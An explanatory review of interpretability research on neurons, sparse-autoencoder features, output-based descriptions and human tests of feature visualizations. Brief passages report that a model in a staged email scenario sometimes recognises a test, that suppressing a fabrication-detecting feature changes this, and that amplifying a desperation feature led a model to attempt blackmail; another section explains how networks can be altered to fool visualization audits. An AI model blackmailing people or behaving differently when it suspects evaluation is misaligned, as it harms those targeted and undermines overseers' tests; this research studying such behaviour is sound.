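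Tigges and colleagues designed tests for each of three reasons that neurons could have proved a poor unit of study. A single neuron might have no identifiable role, or it might respond strongly to inputs too varied for a short description. Its descriptions might also be too vague to predict when it fires.

The team first kept only the strongest activations on each token and set the others to zero. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a follow-up covering 23 models, they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. Removing the other 92.2% raised the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.9%. They did not change the shared expert, which processes every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

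Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If the weak activations matter little, a list of modes is more practical, because it can be useful without covering them.

The team next traced the subcircuit behind a neuron's activations, meaning the earlier neurons that drove it and the later neurons that used its output. They grouped similar subcircuits into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for the vast majority of the neuron's effect. The rest had a small number of modes that mattered. The team also acknowledged that some neurons are polysemantic.

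They grouped activations by subcircuit, so they treated the similarity of the texts as secondary. They cite Murphy and Medin's 1985 work on human categories and suggest that responses that look unrelated may share a pattern, which becomes clear once one knows what computation the responses support.

Finally, the researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

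| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A judge model reads the description and decides whether a passage activates the neuron or is random text | 95% accuracy |
| A model predicts the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the predictions replace the real values | 73% of the restorable damage recovered |
| A model uses the description to write text for the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

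Deleting a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and putting back simulated activations repairs some of the damage. The 73% is this repair as a share of the most that any such repair could achieve. For example, if deleting a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair removed 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean that the simulation removed about 0.0058.

This is the most demanding of the three tests because it depends on how strongly the neuron fires on each token and on whether the errors matter to the model. The 95% figure is easier to achieve, since a vague description can often distinguish activating passages from random ones, as "sport" would for a neuron that responds only to football. Writing text that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in the corpus shows that a description has identified something that drives the neuron. But a writer who knew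 about only one of the neuron's modes could do this by filling a passage with whatever triggers that mode, so success doesn't show that the list of modes is complete.

Rare modes are the easiest to miss. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a Colorado neuron with a rare Tornado mode. If a mode accounts for one in 1,000 of a neuron's strong activations, a random sample of 200 of those activations would miss it about 82% of the time, and the neuron could then seem to have only one mode.

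testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a broader form of this problem. The results depend on which texts the team sampled, while people concerned about safety mostly want to know what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The proposed tests include nonsense text, patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. A neuron might reveal additional modes on such inputs, or it might keep the modes it already has.

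### Whether the number of modes is a choice

An analyst who wants five groups can always get five. K-means tries to reduce the total squared distance between the points and the centres of their groups, and with the best placement of centres this total never rises when another centre is available. Two sets of four points on a line show what the total can and can't reveal:

| Points | One group | Two groups | Three groups | Four groups |
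|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10, 11 | 101 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

In the first set, adding a second group gives nearly all the improvement, so two is a natural number of groups. The points in the second set are evenly spaced, so it has no natural number of groups, though an algorithm will still divide it into as many as the user specifies.

SUSTAIN avoids this problem because its learners are told the correct category after each guess, and a wrong guess creates a new cluster. A neuron's activations come with no such feedback. The usual reply is that the network's circuits can replace it, because two inputs that activate a neuron through different circuits belong to different modes, whatever the analyst expected to find.

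One of the neurons that Dreyer and colleagues examined supports this reply. It seems to respond to triangular shapes, which appear in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs because they look different, as a human viewer probably would. But the contributions from the layer below don't separate them, and the researchers regard both as cases of the same meaning.

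But the same researchers also had to choose the number of groups, *k*. Some neurons in *PURE* seemed to have three meanings, which two groups couldn't separate properly. They tried values of *k* from 2 to 5, and larger values generally made each group more uniform but often brought the groups closer together. They took this as a sign that most neurons are fairly close to having one meaning.

Bağcı and colleagues replaced k-means with HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters of points and leaves ambiguous points out. This is an improvement because the researcher doesn't have to specify the number of clusters. However, HDBSCAN still needs a minimum cluster size, and it will miss any mode with fewer points than that. The clusters it finds also depend on which images the researcher supplies and how many of the strongest activations they include.

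Researchers who use circuits to count a feature's modes must also choose whether to group its activations by their causes or by their effects. The Llama neuron described by Shone and Dunlap promotes the name John whether a prompt concerns a password cracker or a Gospel writer. These prompts have little in common, so different earlier neurons probably activate it in each case. Grouping its activations by cause may therefore give two modes, while grouping them by their effect on the output will give one.

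A researcher can also count the cat-and-car unit's modes by its effects. The unit has one mode if later layers use it only for symmetrical fronts, and two if they combine it with fur to detect cats. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) proposes that real modes work somewhat like this, and that a small set of other active neurons identifies each one. This is still a hypothesis, but a researcher could test it by checking whether those neurons predict the mode on new inputs.

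The number of groups also depends on how far back one traces the circuit. All cat faces reach the cat-and-car unit through *a*, so they form one group in the layer below. One layer earlier, striped cats and black cats might raise *a* through different neurons, and the same procedure would then find more groups. Dreyer and colleagues trace back only to the layer directly below, as do Bağcı and colleagues.

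Naming the groups also brings in human concepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of examples. By that definition, the inputs that activate a neuron always form one concept, and calling the neuron polysemantic means that people have no single word for that concept.

The reply about circuits is therefore partly right. A researcher has to choose the inputs, the part of the circuit to examine and the smallest group worth counting, but can then check in the network whether the activations form separate groups. These choices affect the finding that most neurons have one dominant mode less than they would affect an exact count of modes, because adding or dropping a rare mode hardly changes the share of the largest one. A finer analysis that split the dominant mode itself could affect the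 finding more.

### Feature splitting

A similar problem arises with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), where the analyst chooses how many features the dictionary may contain. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same layer, several narrow features often replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. The standard example, from Bricken and colleagues, concerns base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) recounts that a smaller SAE had one base64 feature, while a larger one had separate features for digits, for letters and for ASCII text encoded in base64.

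Some simple arithmetic shows why training favours the split. Suppose that the network represents a base64 digit as p + 0.5q and a base64 letter as p + 0.5r. Here p is a direction that all base64 text shares, q is specific to digits and r to letters, and all three are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE could reproduce both inputs perfectly in two ways:

| Dictionary | Features needed | Active on a digit | Total activation on a digit |
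|---|---|---|---|
| "Base64", "digit" and "letter" | 3 | "base64" at 1, "digit" at 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Base64 digit" and "base64 letter" | 2 | "base64 digit" at 1.12 | 1.12 |

The total in the last row is √(1² + 0.5²), the length of p + 0.5q. SAE training penalises total activation, so it favours the second dictionary, which also uses fewer features. The network in this example does have a direction for base64 in general, but the training penalty keeps it out of the larger dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* concludes more generally that these methods inevitably split hierarchies, so splitting isn't evidence that a network lacks them.

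The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related problem, absorption, in which a concept's feature doesn't fire on some of the concept's cases. For example, a "base64" feature might stop firing on digits because a narrower digit feature fires instead. Its exemplars would then all be letters and symbols, although the network treats digits as base64 too. Dictionaries that are too small can cause the opposite error, called hedging, by merging concepts that often occur together.

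Bricken and colleagues treated the number of features as a way to set the resolution at which one views a model. That works well if the broad and narrow features are both useful descriptions of the model. But there may be no highest resolution. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that in the extreme, a transcoder's dictionary could give every training example its own feature. (Transcoders resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what a layer does to its input.) A description by modes would then become a list of exemplars.

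*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares transcoders with a method that breaks up the network's weights instead of its activations. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, while the weight-based method used between 6,500 and 7,000 components however much capacity it had. The paper counts a component as used if it was active at least once in a million tokens. A different threshold could change the number, but extra capacity alone no longer made the method split components.

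The number of features an SAE finds can also level off as its dictionary grows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. To test this comparison, the researchers trained small networks on an artificial task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features. The count levelled off when the penalty on total activation was at least 0.1, although at 10 the features disappeared altogether. With a penalty of 0.01, the count kept rising. Someone studying a real language model doesn't know the right count in advance, so they can't use it to choose the penalty.

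Switching off the narrow features one at a time would provide better evidence than counting them. If "base64 digit" and "base64 letter" have different roles, removing each should change the model's output in a different way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no study that established separate roles for the split features it discusses, and it calls for this kind of causal test.

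## The view that a feature is what it does in the network

A test that switches off two features and compares the results defines a feature by its effect. Some researchers apply this definition to every unit and argue that looking for a resemblance among the inputs that activate a unit is the wrong way to find out what it encodes. How similar two inputs look doesn't determine whether the network uses them in the same way.

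### Why similarity doesn't explain a category

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made this kind of argument about human categories in 1985. They pointed out that similarity means little until someone specifies which properties count. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 1,000 kilograms, both weigh less than 1,001 kilograms, and so on without end, so by a simple count of shared properties they have as much in common as any two things. The attention weights in the prototype and exemplar formulas show which features people attend to, but not why.

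Murphy and Medin answered that people have theories, meaning beliefs about how properties cause and explain one another. In one of their examples, a party guest jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, and the onlookers decide that the guest is drunk because drunkenness would explain the jump. Few people would list jumping into pools as a property of drunk people, and the guest need not resemble any drunk person the onlookers remember.

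Tigges and colleagues cite this argument to support their focus on a neuron's role in the computation. A network has no theories in Murphy and Medin's sense, but its weights serve part of the same function. They determine which properties of an input change a unit's activation and what later layers do with the result. If two inputs have the same effect through the same unit, they belong together with respect to that unit, even if a person sees no resemblance between them.

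### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

A neuron's outgoing weights form the fixed vector, v, that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation:

new stream = old stream + activation × v

If v is (0.5, −1, 0), an activation of 2 adds (1, −2, 0) and an activation of 4 adds (2, −4, 0). The neuron always adds a multiple of v, and the input determines which multiple. Shone and Dunlap therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". Steering means changing a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its activity while it runs. Because v doesn't depend on the input, a researcher can study it without collecting inputs that activate the neuron.

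The simplest way to read v, called the logit lens, is to apply the network's last step to it. In that step, the network scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the token's vector with the final residual stream. Using v in place of the residual stream shows which tokens the neuron would promote if v reached the end unchanged. This works reasonably well for neurons in late layers, but later layers can transform what an early neuron adds.

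Researchers at Anthropic corrected for those later layers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, works in four steps:

1. Run the network on 1,000 passages of text.
2. At a chosen layer, calculate how fast each number in the final residual stream would change if each number at that layer rose slightly. Do this for the current token and all later ones. The table of these rates is called a Jacobian.
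3. Average the tables over all positions and passages to get one table, J.
4. Multiply the vector by J, then score the result against every token as the network would.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the list for "John" is (1, 0) and the list for "Mary" is (0, 1). A neuron adds v = (0, 1). The logit lens gives "Mary" a score of 1 and "John" a score of 0. But suppose later layers usually move most of the second number into the first, so that J turns v into (0.9, 0.1). The J-lens then gives "John" 0.9 and "Mary" 0.1, which is closer to the neuron's actual effect.

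Counting later tokens matters because a network often computes information before using it. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) gives the example of a model that looks up basketball as soon as it reads "Michael Jordan". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, but it may well come up later in the text. Nanda reproduced the Anthropic paper's main results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but expected the lens to miss some concepts and report others that are not there. These errors come partly from the average in step 3, since some positions contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, got more reliable readings by sorting activity into clusters, fitting a table to each, and largely discarding the clusters that gave poor readings.

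### The neuron that adds "John"

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to re-examine three common objections to studying neurons: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that layers represent the same concept in different ways, and that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They looked at what neurons contributed to the output, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving a neuron's output to another layer.

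Their clearest case is the Llama neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author, neuron 2,760 in layer 28. It is a gated neuron whose activations are negative whenever its gate is open, so it adds −v. Anyone who read v itself as words would therefore find the words that the neuron suppresses. The two prompts belong together once one knows that both answers contain the same name, much as drunkenness connects the swimmer with people who slur their words.

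In their samples, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. Many neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated inputs may therefore have a coherent output. But the figure describes what a neuron adds on one occasion, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons contribute only one concept. A gated neuron can add v for one input and −v for another, and the words associated with v may be unrelated to those associated with −v.

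The objection about layers was also weaker than it had seemed, because a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when it entered the residual stream at most other layers. Facts were indeed spread out, since making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

This last result makes it harder to define a feature by its effect. Suppose that three neurons each add 2 to the score of "John", and that the next-best answer scores 3. "John" wins by 6 to 3. Switching off any one neuron leaves "John" ahead by 4 to 3, so none of the three has an effect if the test is whether removing it alone changes the answer. Switching off two does change the answer. A neuron's contribution to the score is therefore different from the effect of removing it, and anyone who defines a feature by its effect has to specify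 which of the two they mean.

### When the output corrects the examples

The J-lens also works on SAE features, since each has its own direction. *Verbalizable Representations* describes one whose top examples were scientific and technical passages, on subjects such as neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and the expansion rate of the universe. A reader would probably label it "technical writing", but its top J-lens words included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious".

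The researchers concluded that the feature detects made-up content, and found that it also fires on hoax papers and April Fools' articles. They then tested it in a staged scenario in which a model working as an email assistant has the chance to blackmail an executive. The model's output included a remark that the scenario was a test in 28 of 50 runs normally and in 10 of 50 with the feature suppressed, a drop no one would have expected from the description "technical writing".

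The examples themselves were not wrong, because the passages did share the property of looking fabricated, but only the output words singled it out.

Most SAE features are much harder to read this way. A feature can have a clear function without promoting any particular word. Some track details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation, and their top J-lens words are unrelated to what they appear to detect. The researchers measured how sharply each feature pointed to a few words. Excluding features that simply produce the next word, only about 15% passed their threshold even in the most favourable layer.

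### Descriptions written from outputs

A list of words still has to be turned into a description, and the description has to be tested. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of producing descriptions with the usual method based on top examples. VocabProj uses only the tokens that the feature's vector lines up with. It applies the logit lens to the vector and gives a language model the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange measures the feature's effect by running the network on 32 short random texts with the feature held at a high activation and recording which tokens' scores change most.

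The researchers tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five produce the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the network continues openings such as "I think", then repeat this with two other features chosen at random. A judge reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts it fits.

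| Source of the description | Input test, neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Output test, SAE features in Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 86% | 49% |
| VocabProj | 71% | 57% |
| TokenChange | 74% | 55% |
| Guessing | about 50% | 33% |

Descriptions based on inputs did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test. The gap on the output test was modest, and even the output-based descriptions failed it more than 40% of the time. Combining examples with output words generally gave the best results on both tests, with gains of 6% to 10% over the best single method for Gemma-2. One exception was the input test for Llama's neurons, where the procedure of Choi and colleagues scored highest, at 90%.

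It helps to describe both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the network's output. For example, one feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the network write about war. Either description alone would miss that the feature promotes "war" in settings where people use the word figuratively, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

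A feature's output words can also help researchers find texts that activate it. Some SAE features never fire on the texts researchers run through a model, so they can't be described from examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions to find texts that activated some of these supposedly dead features in Gemma-2. A larger collection of random texts might not have activated them.

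### Adding a feature to a blank image

A vision feature doesn't promote words directly, but many current models pass the output of an image network to a language model. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement to describe features without example photographs. They gave the model a plain white image, added one SAE feature's vector at every position in the image network, and asked the language model what it saw. Random vectors of the same length gave much worse descriptions, so the answers depended on the feature and not only on the prompt.

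The method avoids a mistake that top examples encourage. For one feature, the description based on photographs was of a bird on a blossoming branch, while steering gave a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. The birds only co-occurred with the branches, as the grass did with the footballs. The researchers examined the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most. In 125 of them, steering indicated the background but the description based on photographs named an animal. Because the researchers chose the largest disagreements, this share is weak evidence about features in general.

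Steering alone did worse than photographs on most measures. In one test, the researchers generated new pictures from each description and calculated the chance that such a picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does. For Gemma 3, the chance was 68% with steering alone and 79% with photographs that had the active regions highlighted. Steering the model while it processed the photographs raised the chance to 84%.

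Steering descriptions also improved when the researchers replaced the language model with a larger one and left the image network unchanged. Since the feature stayed the same, what it does depends partly on the network that processes it afterward. A blank image with one vector added everywhere is also no more natural than a picture made by activation maximization. It shows the effect of a feature acting alone, which never happens when the model processes a photograph.

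### Following a feature to the next features

Two features can promote the same words and still play different roles. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner describe such a pair in a May note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). Both features fire on the word "green", have top examples about green in computer code, and promote words for green. Both are also active when the model is asked for the colour of grass, but suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other leaves it unchanged.

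The two features feed into different features. The first connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model write "green", and the second to features for the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. To test this reading, Goel and colleagues asked the model for the code for green. This time, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

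The strength of such a connection comes from another dot product, between the vector one feature adds to the residual stream and the weights with which a later feature reads it. A large value doesn't guarantee that the connection matters. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that superposition can create large weights between two parts that never interact on real text. To learn which effects matter, Goel and colleagues therefore had to go back to the inputs and take into account how often two features are active together.

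They then checked whether connections help to predict effects. They assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, of which only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. The score is

(rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5.

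| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and output words | 0.446 |
| Top examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Top examples did little better than chance, which is unsurprising because the groups were chosen for having members that looked alike. The output words added almost nothing, which is more informative. Connections helped more, but with ten groups the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain, and the best score is still far from 0.

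The same approach separated several features related to desperation. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of talking about it. Amplifying that feature, but none of the others, led Claude Haiku 4.5 to attempt blackmail in a version of the email scenario where it normally refuses.

### A list of output words is also a prototype

Describing a feature by its outputs instead of its inputs still requires summarising. Llama-3.1 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and a neuron's vector changes the score of nearly all of them. The 50 tokens it raises most are the output counterpart of top examples, and they can mislead in the same way. For example, both "green" features would receive the same label.

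The J-lens is also a prototype in the psychologist's sense, since J is an average over contexts. A feature might raise "green" by 4 only in ordinary prose, "FF" by 4 only in web code, and "colour" by 2.5 everywhere. If half the contexts are prose and half are code, the average effects are 2 for "green", 2 for "FF" and 2.5 for "colour". "Colour" comes first on the list, although it is not the strongest effect in any context. Sorting the contexts into groups and averaging within each would describe the feature by its modes.

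Describing a feature by its effects relies on resemblance in another way too. Goel and colleagues could describe the "green" features by the later features they feed into only because the researchers already had some idea of what those later features were. Near the end of the network, the words a feature produces can show what it is. Elsewhere, somebody has to look at examples and decide what they have in common. Murphy and Medin's objection also applies, because a feature has countless effects, and an account of its function has to pick out the ones that matter.

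### Knowing the effect without knowing the occasion

Even a complete account of a neuron's effect would leave out when the effect occurs. Two hypothetical neurons could add exactly the same vector, though one fires on questions about the Gospels and the other on questions about password crackers. A description by output would be "adds John" for both, which wouldn't help anyone predict which of them would respond to a new prompt. Training sets the incoming and outgoing weights separately, so neither can be worked out from the other.

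Few researchers defend the view that a feature is only its effect on the network's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues hold that a feature's causal role includes both how inputs activate it and how it changes outputs. *Verbalizable Representations* gives clear examples of descriptions that cover both. It uses features from a transcoder, which have separate vectors for reading and writing. The J-lens words for one feature's reading vector are "water" in several languages and common French words such as "avec" and "dans". The words for its writing vector are "eau", the French for water, and fragments that begin the same way. The feature helps to start the word "eau" when the text is in French and about water.

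That sentence gives a condition and an effect, and neither depends on finding a typical input. Another feature in the same network helps add two-digit numbers. Its reading vector responds to evidence that the sum ends in 5 and that its last two digits are near 95, and its writing vector promotes numbers ending in 95 and suppresses their neighbours. A list of the sums that activate the feature would show that they end in 95, but not that the feature combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit.

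## Whether synthetic or real examples let people predict a response

A good description of a unit should let people predict how it will respond to a new input. On the prototype view, the best description is the input that activates the unit most, so people who have seen images made by activation maximization should predict well. The exemplar view holds that varied real inputs describe the unit better, which implies that people should predict better after seeing photographs. Researchers have tested this with image networks, but they compared kinds of pictures, so the results don't cover descriptions by modes or by effects.

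### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran the first such test on units in the middle of the network InceptionV1. Each unit was a neuron repeated at every position in the image, with its activation averaged over those positions. In most trials, participants saw nine reference images that activated the unit very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. The references were either photographs or images synthesized with Olah and colleagues' method. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and tried to pick the one that activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and people who saw no references did little better.

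| Reference images | Correct with synthesized images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong image only, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

When people answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, and they were very confident much more often. Experts did no better than laypeople. People scored only slightly higher on units that Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, so an unlucky choice of units doesn't explain the result.

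Reference photographs might have an unfair advantage over synthetic images when the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units respond to natural images. This is a fair answer, but the test photographs, like the reference photographs, came from the extremes of the activation range. A participant who mistook the curve detector for a clock detector would probably still choose correctly, because the new photograph would often show a clock too.

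A participant can also succeed by elimination, using the weak references to work out what the unit doesn't respond to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strong references with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation ranking, which carry little information about the unit. People still scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Scores from this task are therefore somewhat inflated, and by different amounts for different networks. But elimination doesn't fully explain the advantage of photographs, because people also did better with photographs than with synthetic images when they saw one strong image and no weak ones.

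### Covering part of a picture

The main argument for synthesized images was that they separate what causes a unit to respond, such as a football, from what merely appears alongside it, such as grass. Asking people to choose between two unrelated photographs hardly tests this, because someone who thinks the football unit detects grass will usually still pick the one that activates it more.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a better test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, one with a square patch where it reduced the activation most and the other with the patch where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who believed the football unit detected grass would tend to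 choose the copy with the ball covered.

Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, took part. One group saw no reference images, and the others saw synthesized images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important region. People scored about 60% without references and 66% to 68% with any of the four kinds. Two of the researchers, who knew the task well, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better.

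Simple rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the photograph's main object was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose patch covered the more uniform area. Seeing reference images of any kind therefore added only a few points to what people could score by assuming that units respond to prominent objects.

Synthesized images did not show the causal advantage claimed for them, but the photographs' advantage disappeared too. Testing participants online doesn't explain this, because photographs again helped more when Zimmermann and colleagues repeated part of the earlier experiment online. A likelier explanation is that photographs did better in the first task partly because they resembled the test photographs, which helps less when both choices are copies of one picture. The occlusion test is also coarse. A large square can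 cover the ball and much of the grass, and for some pictures the two patches changed the activation by similar amounts.

### Better synthetic images

Both experiments used images synthesized with the method of Olah and colleagues, and later methods produce more recognisable pictures. One of them, MACO, treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It fixes the strength of each pattern at its average in natural photographs and lets the search shift only the patterns' positions, so the search can't fill the image with unnaturally strong fine detail.

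*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO and evaluated it in an occlusion test with 174 participants and output units from three networks. People chose correctly more often with MACO images than with images from the older method, which were not reliably better than no images.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changed the goal of the search to matching the activity that real images produce. For a unit inside the network, the method collects the image patches that activate the unit most and records their activity in earlier layers. It then builds an image with a similar spread of activity, giving more weight to whatever contributes to the unit's response. In an occlusion test with 42 people and nine inner units of ResNet-50, participants were right 95% of the time with these images, 89% with MACO and 87%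 with the older method. If each person answered three questions per method, as the design implies, the lead over MACO is eight answers out of 126.

Neither study included a group that saw photographs, so the newer images may or may not help people predict a response as well as real examples do. Success with the VITAL images would also be unusual support for the prototype view. The method averages the activity that real examples produce and makes a picture to match, rather than looking for the input with the highest activation, so the result is closer to a psychologist's prototype than to a feature's single best input.

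### Larger and newer networks

A larger network might be easier to interpret because it has more neurons and so less need to store features in superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by repeating the two-photograph choice task on nine networks. These ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. About 30 people judged each of the roughly 84 units per network.

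With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network, and no newer network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. People also scored higher with photographs than with synthesized images for every network where the researchers tried both. The researchers left out synthesized images for vision transformers because they found no method of making them that they could justify. Synthesized images helped people more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, but photographs still helped far more.

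These experiments tested neurons, some of which may be hard to interpret because of superposition. Colin and colleagues cite their earlier paper, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), as evidence that testing only neurons can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others. In 2026 they therefore tested SAE features from six vision transformers, with 377 participants.

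The researchers also replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that participants couldn't solve by elimination. In one, participants clicked where they thought a feature was active in a new photograph. A click on a spot with average activation scored 50, and a click on the strongest spot scored 100. In the other, participants described the feature in words. The researchers measured how well each description matched the feature's top examples and how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

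The median clicking score was 86 for a standard transformer trained on labelled images. Among general-purpose networks of similar size, it was about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3 and 71 for SigLIP and DINOv2. People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, so confidence is a poor guide to whether examples have conveyed what a feature does. Features active in a small part of the image were easier to locate and describe, although a comparison of six networks can reveal only strong relationships.

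Every participant saw a synthesized image together with nine top photographs and maps of where the feature was active, so the scores can't show which of these helped. The clicking task also tests whether people can locate where a feature fires, and someone could do well at it without being able to tell which photographs don't activate the feature.

### Networks altered to mislead

Participants can predict a unit's response from a synthesized image only if the image reflects how the unit treats photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can break this link. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images at any stage of activation maximization. In simplified form, they then added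 three units:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a large number that silences either B or C, depending on E. With k = 100, the circuit works like this:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image partway through synthesis | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

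A gives the same value as the feather unit for photographs but the same value as the doughnut unit during synthesis, so the search produces an image of a doughnut. When the researchers did this to every output unit of InceptionV1, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method needs no classifier. Synthesized images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so this method adds a component that stays at zero for photographs and takes over when activation exceeds the level they reach. With this change, all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produced nearly the same synthesized image, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

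Someone who saw only the synthetic image of a doughnut would mispredict how the altered unit responds to feathers and to doughnuts, while the photographs that activate it most would correctly show feathers. But Geirhos and colleagues note that other researchers have manipulated real examples too.

### Networks that nobody altered

Ordinary training would not obviously produce such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unaltered InceptionV1. They synthesized an image for each output category and compared the activity it produced in every layer with the activity photographs produced. A score of 1 means that the image resembles photographs of its category as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other categories do. Scores stayed near 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, then rose.

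They concluded that these images don't explain how the network processes natural ones. That is a reason for caution, but the images can still help people predict responses. Borowski and colleagues' participants reached 82% accuracy with images made by the same method for the same network, though for inner units rather than output units.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a unit's highest and lowest points guarantee very little about the rest of its responses. Suppose two units each take two inputs between 0 and 1:

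first unit = 0.9x + 0.1y

second unit = 0.1x + 0.9y

Suppose two features both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0). At (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Someone who knew only the extremes couldn't tell whether a feature's response to a new input would be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Tagade and Rumbelow reply that test sets have the same weakness, because two networks can agree on every test image and differ on the next one. Exemplars have it too, since nine photographs don't determine a unit's response to a tenth. The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every possible unit, but people looking at images from a trained network may still guess well because they know something about what photographs contain.

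In response to the check on internal activity, they constrained the search better. It starts from an image to which the network assigns about equal probability for every category, changes pixels directly, and penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. They also tuned the random shifts and rotations to make the internal activity more natural. For InceptionV1, the average correlation with typical activity for the category was 0.56 for their images, 0.50 for photographs of that category and 0.40 for other photographs. On the scale of Geirhos and colleagues, this would be (0.56 − 0.40) / (0.50 − 0.40) = 1.6, where real photographs score 1. Scores above 1 are possible because these correlations compare each image with an average over 100 photographs instead of with single ones.

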